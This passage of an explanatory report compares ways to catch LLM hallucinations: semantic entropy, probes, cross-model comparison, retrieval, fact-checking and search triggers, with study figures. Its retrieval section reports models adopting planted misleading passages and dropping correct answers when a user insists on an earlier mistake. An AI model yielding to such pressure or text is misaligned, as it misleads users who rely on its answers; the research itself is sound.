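In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford examined those least uncertain answers. They gave four small models 1,000 questions from each of three sets: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medical exams (MedicalQA). They calculated semantic entropy from ten samples. They also trained a correctness probe for each model and question set, and a simple classifier that combined the probe's score with the entropy. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

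| Questions | Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
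| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

On trivia questions, many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, so semantic entropy couldn't rank them. The probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

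Tied entropy scores limit how far a threshold can reduce the error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 400 answers have zero entropy, and 60 of those 400 are wrong. The strictest threshold accepts all 400, so the error rate can't fall below 15% unless the model declines every question. Phillips and colleagues observed such a limit for Ministral on the biomedical questions, where no method that relied on entropy alone could reduce the error rate to 15% while the model still answered a useful share of questions. Adding the probe lowered the minimum error rate.

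Combining the scores improved the entropy measures that need less compute more consistently than it improved semantic entropy, although Phillips and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across the three sets of questions. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only 5 of 12 cases. Qwen gained the most on trivia questions, where its AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.910, while the AUROC for Llama and Ministral fell on all three sets. Each result comes from only 150 test questions, so most of the small differences could be due to chance.

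A method's error rate can improve even when its AUROC falls. For Ministral on the biomedical questions, adding the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791, but it also reduced the excess error rate from 13.2 to 11.4 percentage points. The excess error rate is the difference between the method's error rate and that of a perfect ranking, averaged over all possible thresholds. A developer who needs very few errors might therefore reasonably choose the combination with the probe, despite its lower AUROC.

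The probe reads the model's internal state just before the model starts to write, so it predicts whether the model will get the question right, not whether a particular answer is true. As with other probes, its predictions may depend partly on the question's topic. The study covers only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger models may have different weaknesses.

### Uncertainty about the weights

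In principle, a developer could measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing the many settings of the model's weights that would fit the training text about equally well. If those settings give different answers to a question, the text doesn't determine the answer.

Scientists already do something similar with simulations. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes how Peter Coveney and colleagues tested CovidSim, the epidemic model that influenced Britain's response to COVID-19, by running it thousands of times with different plausible input values. In one scenario, the average predicted death toll was almost double that of the single run in an influential report.

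This approach becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Trying just two values for each of ten parameters takes 1,024 runs, and for 60 parameters it would take more than a billion billion. Coveney told Highfield that standard methods can handle only about ten. CovidSim had 940 parameters, but each had a meaning, such as how long people are infected before they can infect others, so the team could pick out 60 that looked important. They then found that 19 of those dominated the predictions. A language model has billions of weights, and few if any have a meaning that would help researchers choose which ones to test.

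In October 2026, Coveney and Wouter Edeling published a method that estimates how uncertainty in a network's weights affects some of its predictions, without first identifying the important weights. As Highfield notes, nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

An approximation that takes fewer resources is to add random noise to one model's weights and compare the answers of the altered copies. Hamidieh and colleagues found that this sometimes helped, but less than comparing models from different companies. The altered copies all come from the same trained model, so they probably share most of its errors.

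If the training text states a falsehood often enough, every setting of the weights that fits the text well will reproduce it, so even a perfect measurement of weight uncertainty would not reveal the error.

### Comparing models from different companies

Training several large models just to compare them is too expensive for most developers, but different companies have already trained their own. Hamidieh and colleagues, most of them at MIT, took advantage of this with five models from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their method calculates three quantities from the answers:

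self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose a model always answers Murakami, while a quarter of the other models' answers are Murakami and the rest are Fosse. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, the model's self-disagreement is 0 and its total uncertainty is 0.75. A model that always answered Fosse would have a total uncertainty of only 0.25. Comparing models therefore distinguishes two answers that would seem equally certain if each model were only sampled on its own.

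Hamidieh and colleagues call a model's disagreement with itself aleatoric, but this mislabels uncertainty that comes from missing facts, as comparing several specially trained models also can. If every model guesses a different birthday for the chemist, the "epistemic" part is close to zero. This may be one reason the epistemic score alone did poorly on trivia questions, with an average AUROC of 0.60. The total is a better guide because it is high when the model's answers differ from each other or from other models' answers.

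For a fair comparison, each question had ten answers, either all from one model or two from each of the five. The table shows the AUROC on ten tasks, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Self-disagreement | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Questions people typed into a search engine | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Questions that are sometimes ambiguous | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Questions that combine facts from several documents | 0.58 | 0.73 |
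| Conversations about a passage | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Questions about scientific papers | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Translation from German to English | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Summaries of news articles | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Total uncertainty had the higher average on all ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, the wrong ones had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones, so the comparison exposes some consistent errors. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

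Each task had only 100 questions, so small differences mean little. In a separate comparison on trivia questions, two answers from each of the five models gave an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 in the table. The gain over sampling one model was also larger in that comparison. One answer from each model reached 0.89, while 20 answers from a single model reached 0.77.

Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches. Comparing the models' answers suits questions with one correct answer better than tasks like summarization, where two good summaries can have little in common. It also doesn't show which model is right when they disagree, so a developer still needs a way to decide.

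### Errors that models share

Comparing models can't expose an error that they all make. Hamidieh and colleagues expect models that are all wrong to usually give different wrong answers, but they acknowledge that the method can underestimate uncertainty if the models have similar training data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

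Some of these models share a developer or architecture, but that doesn't explain most of the agreement. A regression suggests that two models of average accuracy, with different developers and architectures, would still choose the same wrong option about 40% of the time on the first leaderboard. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this trend continues, comparing models could become less useful as they improve.

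Suppose a second model fails half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Comparing their answers would then miss 30% of the first model's errors. That share should be lower for open questions, such as birthdays, because they have many more possible wrong answers.

The comparison with random choices also doesn't account for how tempting some wrong options are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten tests. For each pair, they used the remaining models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would match anyway. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible agreement, pairs averaged about 0.14. The average was 0.17 for pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for pairs that wrote least alike.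 They measured this similarity by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to the two models' texts. A developer could use the similarity measure to choose models for comparison.

This correction understates the problem for error detection. If every model gives the same tempting wrong answer, Tieman and Markou treat much of that agreement as chance, but a check that compares models would still accept the answer.

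Total uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.56 on the misconception questions in the MIT experiment, barely better than guessing. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers, but it could also have happened because the models had all learned the same misconceptions.

Gaps in the training data may also lead different models to make the same errors. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied made-up names in code written in Rust, a programming language. More than one model invented 55% of the made-up module names, compared with 25% of the other made-up names. The paper suggests incomplete training data as an explanation but didn't test it.

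Models can also agree on an answer that only looks wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined science questions on which four models all gave the same answer but didn't match the answer key. In one case, all four gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key expressed the same quantity per gram. The models had followed a common convention, so this shouldn't count as a shared false belief.

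### Checking for evidence in text

Training text can reveal an unsupported claim however confident the model is. *QuCo-RAG* uses the 4 trillion tokens of text behind the OLMo 2 models to decide when a model should search for documents. It applies two checks:

- *Before the model answers*, a program counts how often the names in the question appear in the text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches.
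- *As the model writes*, another program extracts the claims from each sentence and checks whether the two names in a claim ever appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. If they never do, it searches and the model rewrites the sentence.

When asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*, the model correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski but invented a mother, "Anna Żuławski". Because the two names never appear together in the training text, the program ran a search, and the model then gave the right name, Małgorzata Braunek. On the same question, a method that relied on the model's own uncertainty accepted the wrong director.

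With OLMo 2 13B, the system answered 41.7% of one set of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 29.7% for the best competing retrieval method. The same counts also helped models whose training data are secret, raising GPT-5-chat's score from 51.0% to 59.7%. The counts probably work for these models because large collections of web text overlap. That overlap is also a reason to expect different companies' models to share gaps.

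These scores depend on both the quality of the search and the warning that triggered it. As a detector, the second check flagged only about half of the false sentences in a sample of wrong answers. In 59% to 68% of the cases it missed, the two names appeared together in the text, but in a different relationship from the one claimed. It would also miss the Murakami error, because "Murakami" and "Nobel Prize" often appear together. Co-occurrence counts are therefore good at catching invented connections but not overshadowing.

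Co-occurrence counts seem more useful than the phrase counts that Zhang and colleagues tested, because they show whether any passage could support a claim rather than how familiar its wording is. Neither count helps with events after the collection ends.

A more direct test is to show the model evidence against its answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) did this with medical questions on which all eight sampled answers agreed. Retrieved counter-evidence changed the majority answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where the model was wrong, depending on the question set, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it was right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without giving it any documents, changed none of the 746 unanimous answers, so the changes came from the new information rather than the pressure to reconsider.

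If counter-evidence changes a model's answer, that is a real but weak sign that the answer was wrong. For one medical model, 6.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and counter-evidence changed 15.4% of the wrong answers and 3.7% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 unanimous answers, about 44 would therefore change, but only about 10 of them would have been wrong. The other 52 or so wrong answers would not change.

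## Retrieval and fact-checking compared with measuring uncertainty

If a model gives ten different birthdays for the chemist, a high uncertainty score correctly signals that the answer is unreliable, but it doesn't supply the right date. That has to come from outside the model. A developer can retrieve documents before the model answers or check the answer against a source afterwards.

In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) measured how much outside text can help on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Mistral Small 4 got 39.1% right from memory and 83.0% after three rounds of passages. A perfect uncertainty score would have made the model decline every question it got wrong from memory, but the model would still have got only 39.1% right. Even with the passages, 17.0% of its answers were wrong, and the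 test favored retrieval because the three rounds always included the supporting text.

### How retrieval works

Most systems follow three steps:

1. *Search.* A program compares the question with the passages in a collection. Some programs count shared words and give rare words more weight. Others convert the question and the passages into lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's.
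2. *Insert.* The program places the best few passages, often five, in the prompt.
3. *Answer.* The model predicts its answer token by token as usual, but the probabilities now depend on the passages too.

*Search agents* repeat these steps. The model writes its own queries, chooses which pages to open and decides when it has read enough.

For the Nobel question, a passage announcing Fosse's prize should make "Jon Fosse" by far the most probable answer, even if the model would rate "Murakami" more probable without it. But the search may miss that passage or return one that supports a wrong answer, and the model may ignore a good passage.

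Search helps most with events after the knowledge cutoff. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, each with a "not enough information" option. They gave the questions to five commercial models with and without web search. With search, GPT-5 mini's right answers rose from 37% to 83%, and its wrong answers fell from about 14% to about 3%. Grok 4 Fast's right answers rose from 24% to 83%, and its wrong answers fell from about 7% to about 1%. The models declined the remaining questions. Some of the right answers without search were presumably lucky guesses among four options.

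The quality of the search matters a great deal. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave models about 2,000 trivia questions with passages from two sources. One was a small pool of documents that came with each question and usually contained the answer. The other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

| Model and source | Right, no passages | Right, five passages | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
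|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, small pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. For the 8B model, searching Wikipedia changed the outcome on more than a quarter of the questions, but it helped about as often as it hurt, so overall accuracy barely changed. The larger model got more questions right without searching, so there were more right answers that searching could turn wrong, and searching lowered its overall accuracy.

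### When the passages don't contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text *sufficient* if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that the error means a server can't find a page is relevant but insufficient, while one that names the physics laboratory CERN is sufficient. The story about the room is a popular myth, so the example also shows that sufficient text can be false. The definition deliberately allows this because a developer has to judge the passages before anyone knows the right answer.

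Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It classified 55.4% of the questions in MuSiQue, a set that requires several steps of reasoning, as having insufficient text. Leading models of the time still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text, partly from memory and partly by guessing, but they often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined.

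Adding passages also made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is intended, since the passages did answer many of the questions. More worryingly, Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and to 66.1% when the passages did not contain enough information to answer. The questions with insufficient passages may be harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase. A related passage may encourage a model to guess, much as a familiar name can.

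Some newer models are better than others at declining to answer when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave each model questions it had got wrong from memory, along with passages that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Gemma 4 31B declined 57.8% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano declined less than 1% of the time and answered 98.6% of the time. Most of the prompts also included the model's earlier wrong answer, which probably made declining less likely.

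Uncertainty is still useful at this stage. Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's self-rated confidence and a label for whether the text was sufficient, then used it to decide when the model should decline. Among the questions the model answered, the share it got right was up to 10 percentage points higher than with confidence alone, although there was no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue. Declining whenever the text was insufficient would have discarded every correct answer the models gave without sufficient text, though it would have been simpler.

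### When a passage misleads the model

For *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2026), Zhou, Medina and Chawla used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite accurate passages so that they supported plausible wrong answers. They then asked three models with roughly 7 to 12 billion weights the same questions 15 times each, with no passage, an accurate one or a misleading one. When given misleading passages, the models answered most questions wrong in nearly every sample.

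Measuring the models' uncertainty did not reveal these errors. The researchers picked out questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one. Its measured uncertainty stayed low on these questions and often fell. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B gave the outdated answer "Joe Biden" when asked who the US president was. When the prompt claimed that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model answered with that name, and the raw score of its first token was 45.3, compared with 30.6 for "Joe" in the earlier answer.

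This measure of uncertainty is calculated from raw scores, not probabilities, and the published comparison averages only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each answer, which may not be the ones that state the fact. So the experiment shows that models were consistently wrong and that one measure of uncertainty didn't detect the errors, but it doesn't show how much probability the models gave any single wrong answer.

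Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, found the same problem without anyone planting false passages. The question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search kept returning material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and all five samples named Ramesses II. Asking again couldn't help, because every sample read the same material. In symbols:

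p(answer | question) = Σ p(answer | question, passages) × p(passages | question)

The sum runs over all the sets of passages that the search might return. If the search always returns the same set, only one term is left. Sampling then measures how much the model's answer varies given those passages, but not whether they were the right ones.

Across six question sets, all five sampled answers agreed in 42% of the errors made by a system that searched a network of linked facts, and in 59% of those made by a system that searched ordinary text by similarity. Julka treats these figures as upper limits on how often a faulty search is to blame, since a mistaken reference answer or an overconfident model would produce the same pattern. Still, a developer who adds retrieval and keeps using semantic entropy as the safety check could easily miss half of the remaining errors.

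Retrieval sometimes makes a model less certain. When a model graded answers in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), retrieved text raised its uncertainty on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the question set, and lowered it on most of the others. The increases were most common where the sources disagreed or were only partly relevant, which is when a warning is useful. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that standard uncertainty measures may not rise when the evidence contradicts the model's answer.

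### When the model ignores a good passage

A user who doubts an answer will often ask the chatbot to check it, which leaves the wrong answer in the conversation. To test the effect, Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages containing the right answer, with and without the model's own earlier mistake in the conversation. When the mistake appeared as a confident statement, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points. When the user insisted that the mistake was correct, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 12.6. When gpt-oss no longer gave the right answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake.

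Listing 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of documents containing the answer that the search found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points. Putting the right page at the top of the list often didn't help either, because the agents didn't open it. Placing the decisive passage directly in the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with an irrelevant passage. Even with that passage, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of turns in 19 of 51 attempts, without answering.

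The researchers chose questions that the models had already got wrong, so failures should be less common in ordinary use. Still, the result suggests that it is an easy precaution to check a doubtful answer in a new conversation that doesn't contain it.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Fact-checking starts from a finished answer. Suppose a model writes, "The Norwegian writer Jon Fosse, born in 1961, won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature." A checker works through it as follows:

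1. *Split the answer into claims.* Here there are three: Fosse is a Norwegian writer, he was born in 1961, and he won the prize.
2. *Find evidence for each.* The checker searches the web or a trusted collection.
3. *Compare.* A model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

A biography of Fosse would support the first and third claims and contradict the second, since he was born in 1959. The checker therefore finds both the error and its correction. Zhou and colleagues describe one such system, SAFE, in which language-model agents run the searches.

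Fact-checking takes about one search and one judgement for each claim, while measuring semantic entropy claim by claim takes about three extra replies for each. Measuring uncertainty takes much less work than fact-checking only if the developer uses token probabilities or a trained probe.

With a good source, checking can also be far more accurate than measuring uncertainty. On Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists, semantic entropy was barely better than guessing, while checking the answers against full profiles separated right from wrong almost perfectly. The comparison is direct, since both methods were tested on the same model and the same errors, but it favored checking because the profiles were sure to contain the decisive fact.

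Checking answers against retrieved documents can still favor a wrong answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested a method that takes several answers from search agents and selects the one that the retrieved documents support best. On 616 questions where at least one answer was right, it picked a right one 590 times. In 24 of the 26 failures, the selected answer rested on a wrong conclusion from documents about the right topic. These answers looked well supported, so the method missed their errors, just as measuring uncertainty can miss confident errors.

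Stricter checks leave fewer errors but reject many right answers. Julka accepted an answer only if the samples agreed and both the passages and the network of linked facts supported it. The share of right answers rose from 69.7% overall to 91.9% among those accepted, but only 7.7% of answers passed. Out of 1,000 answers, 77 would pass, including about 6 wrong ones, and about 626 right answers would be rejected. Few users would accept so many rejections except in fields such as medicine, where someone can review the rejected answers.

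Simple rules can replace some of this work. If a chatbot cites an article, a program can look up the title in a library catalogue and reject the citation if there is no match. This takes one lookup and no judgement by a model, and it works just as well on a reference that the model invents in every sample. It doesn't check whether a real article supports the claim attached to it. A similar rule checks whether two names ever appear together in a large body of text. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) gives three examples of false claims that this rule rejected and GPT-4o-mini accepted, including a wrong postal code for the town of Ronkonkoma in New York. Because these three examples were chosen for the paper, they don't show how often the rule succeeds.

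Even the more careful kind of rule counts a passage as support for an answer when the passage only mentions it. Joren and colleagues labelled passages as sufficient whenever the right answer appeared in them. These labels were correct 81% of the time, almost as often as those from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another (83%). A fact-checker doesn't have the right answer, so it would have to look for the language model's answer and would miss the Murakami error, just as co-occurrence counts do.

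### When the source has the same gap

No search can find the chemist's birthday if nobody has published it. A checker that treats unsupported claims as false will reject every date, including the right one, while a checker that treats them as true will accept every date. The only sensible verdict is that the evidence leaves the claim open. Measuring the model's uncertainty can still show that the model is guessing.

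A language model used as the checker may also fill the gap from its own memory. This is risky because different models often make the same mistakes, so a second model may well accept the Great Wall claim unless it reads a source that corrects the error.

The source could contain the error, so for common misconceptions, the choice of source matters more than the choice of method. Many web pages still repeat the Great Wall claim, and a checker that finds one will mark the answer as supported. The user then gets a false statement with a citation, which is probably more convincing than the same statement without one.

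### Using uncertainty to decide when to search

Searching takes time and can turn right answers into wrong ones, so many developers want the model to search only when necessary. The usual method is to have the model answer from memory, measure its confidence in that answer, and search if the confidence is below a threshold. Yona and colleagues, who favour this approach, add that a model with web access also needs an estimate of its own uncertainty to determine how much to rely on the search results.

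Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 ways of deciding whether to search, 27 of them based on standard uncertainty scores. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six question sets. The last three sets in the table require several steps of reasoning. Always searching means one search per question.

| Question set | Never search | Always search | Best uncertainty trigger | Searches per question with the trigger |
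|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.99 |

On TriviaQA, the trigger beat both simple policies and avoided nearly three quarters of the searches. On the other sets, the model's uncertainty was high for almost every question, so it searched almost every time and did about as well as it would have by always searching. The researchers picked the best uncertainty score for each set by its test results, which slightly overstates the trigger's performance. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a system that searched about three times per question reached 45.6%, so on questions with several steps, searching repeatedly helped more than deciding carefully whether to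 search once.

Dong and colleagues prove how much a trigger could gain. Suppose five passages correct a share r of all answers and spoil a share h. A perfect trigger searches when passages would correct the answer and never when they would spoil it. Its accuracy is therefore the accuracy without passages plus r, which is the same as the accuracy with passages plus h. So it beats the better of the two simple policies by the smaller of r and h:

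largest possible gain = min(r, h)

With Wikipedia passages, a perfect retrieval trigger would improve Qwen3 8B's score by 13.2 points. With the small pools, it would add only 3.7 points, because good passages rarely do harm and always retrieving them works nearly as well. A real trigger, limited to an average of two passages per question, gained 5.1 points with Wikipedia and 1.1 with the pools.

The confidence check also takes time. The 8B model needed about 107 milliseconds to answer a trivia question from memory, and about 132 to retrieve one Wikipedia passage and answer from it. A confidence trigger adds the 107 milliseconds to every question, so it is faster than always reading one passage only if it skips more than 107/132, or 81%, of the searches.

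*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) repeated the comparison with more recent models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5) on 3,000 questions. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with a reference answer. The average score was 0.401 without search, 0.467 with a search every time and 0.483 when the model's stated confidence determined whether to search. Using stated confidence retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always searching but used 28.2% more tokens, because the model first had to write an answer and a confidence score.

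That small advantage may have little to do with uncertainty. In three of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the trigger sent at least 99.8% of questions to search, which is nearly the same as always searching. The trigger still scored 0.013 to 0.017 higher in those three, about as much as its average lead of 0.016. Chance, or differences in how the two procedures prompted the model, are more likely to explain those leads than uncertainty is. Only three of the 18 differences were statistically significant, and in one of those, always searching scored higher.

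Smaller studies are also inconclusive. *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025) found one trigger that beat constant searching in a test of 25 questions while using half as many searches, but constant searching did better in another of its comparisons. Overall, a good trigger saves searches on easy questions and keeps a bad search engine from turning right answers into wrong ones. There is little evidence that it makes a system with a good search engine more accurate.

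### What a consistent error does to the trigger

A search trigger based on uncertainty works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. Chhikara's experiment included a trigger that ran a search whenever Mistral Small 4 reported less than 70% confidence. The model's reported confidence was so high that it searched only 0.07 times per question. It got 42.1% of questions right, barely more than from memory alone and about half its score with all the passages.

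Recalibrating the scores, so that 70% confidence meant roughly a 70% chance of being right, fixed the excess confidence, but overall accuracy remained low. The model now searched 2.44 times per question, and 83.1% of the answers it gave were right. But it answered only 55.7% of the questions, so its overall accuracy rose to just 46.3%. On MuSiQue, where it answered only 7.3% of the questions, overall accuracy fell from 15.9% to 3.3%. Chhikara had fitted the correction to answers given from memory, and after three rounds of retrieval the corrected scores were less accurate than the originals. A developer would also need to recalibrate for answers based on evidence.

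Recalibration also doesn't change the ranking of answers, so it can't single out a consistent error. Suppose the four models in the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues had searched only when their two answers to a question disagreed, and every search had produced the right answer. They would still have got 9% to 20% of all questions wrong, because they would never have searched when they repeated a wrong answer.

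Misconceptions are even harder to detect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA. The average was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, both close to zero, and the AUROC was 0.58. A search trigger based on this score would miss many of the answers that most needed checking. Probes of the model's internal state reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on the same test, so they might make a better trigger if they also work on questions unlike those used to train them.

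Models don't always rely on uncertainty when they decide to search. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions but only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Wording may explain part of this difference, because 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and almost none of the general-knowledge questions did. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without, where the score is the share of questions on which a model searched and answered correctly, minus roughly the share on which it failed to search.

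A rule that always searches when a question contains "latest" or "current" would help with some outdated answers. It would trigger a search when someone asks which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, even if the model is sure that the answer is Tokyo. It would miss "Who runs the company?", although that answer depends just as much on the date.

A model can also detect that it lacks information and still not look it up. Mistral Small didn't search on 152 of 191 news questions, but it declined to answer 90 of those. It searched on the other 39 and answered 38 correctly. Better uncertainty scores wouldn't have helped it much, since it already seemed to detect that it lacked the information but didn't search for it.

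### Is uncertainty the better remedy?

The answer depends on whether a usable source exists, what the developer can afford, and whether the user needs a warning or an answer.

| Method | Needs a source? | Can supply the right answer? | Helps with consistent errors? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | No | No | No | About ten extra answers |
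| Always searching | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model gets a good passage and uses it | A search and a longer prompt |
| Searching when unsure | Yes | Yes | No | A confidence check every time and some searches |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the source is right | A search and a judgement for each claim |
| Checking that a citation exists | A catalogue | No | Yes, if the citation is invented | One lookup |

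Retrieval is the better remedy when a published fact is rare in the training text, overshadowed by more common facts, or newer than the training text. It can replace a wrong answer with the right one even when the model is confident, whereas measuring uncertainty can at best make the model decline to answer. When no source records the fact, retrieval can't supply it, and a measure of uncertainty may be the only thing that stops the model from inventing an answer.

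Measuring uncertainty doesn't always take less computation than retrieval. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, always searching used 2.3 times as many tokens as answering from memory, while semantic entropy requires generating about ten more answers. Token probabilities and probes take far less computation than either, and they make sense for a service that handles huge numbers of easy questions or has to reply instantly. A developer can also use them as a second check on retrieved answers, as long as they don't replace comparing those answers with the retrieved passages.

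The more serious limit on retrieval and fact-checking is that they need a reliable source. Many questions concern private records or local matters that no reliable collection covers, and Qwen3 32B did worse with a poor search engine than with no search. Before adding search, developers should therefore test it on a sample of users' questions and count both the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it turns wrong.

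## Fine-tuning compared with measuring uncertainty

A developer without a good source to search can fine-tune the model instead. Fine-tuning can add missing facts, such as the chemist's birthday once someone has found it. It can also teach the model that, when it lacks a fact, it should answer "I don't know" or report how likely its answer is to be right.

Fine-tuning serves the same purpose as measuring a model's uncertainty only when it teaches the model to abstain or report its confidence. Fine-tuning that adds facts is an alternative to retrieval, since both can replace a wrong answer with a right one.

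### Training a model on facts it doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first established which facts Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. About 36% of the questions fell into this group, including "Where is Benedict located?" (in Hubbard County). They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts.

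The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the answers it already knew. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the training set but had become less accurate on the test questions. A copy trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of questions about the best-known facts at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

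A simple formula fits the results for sets that mixed known and unknown facts:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

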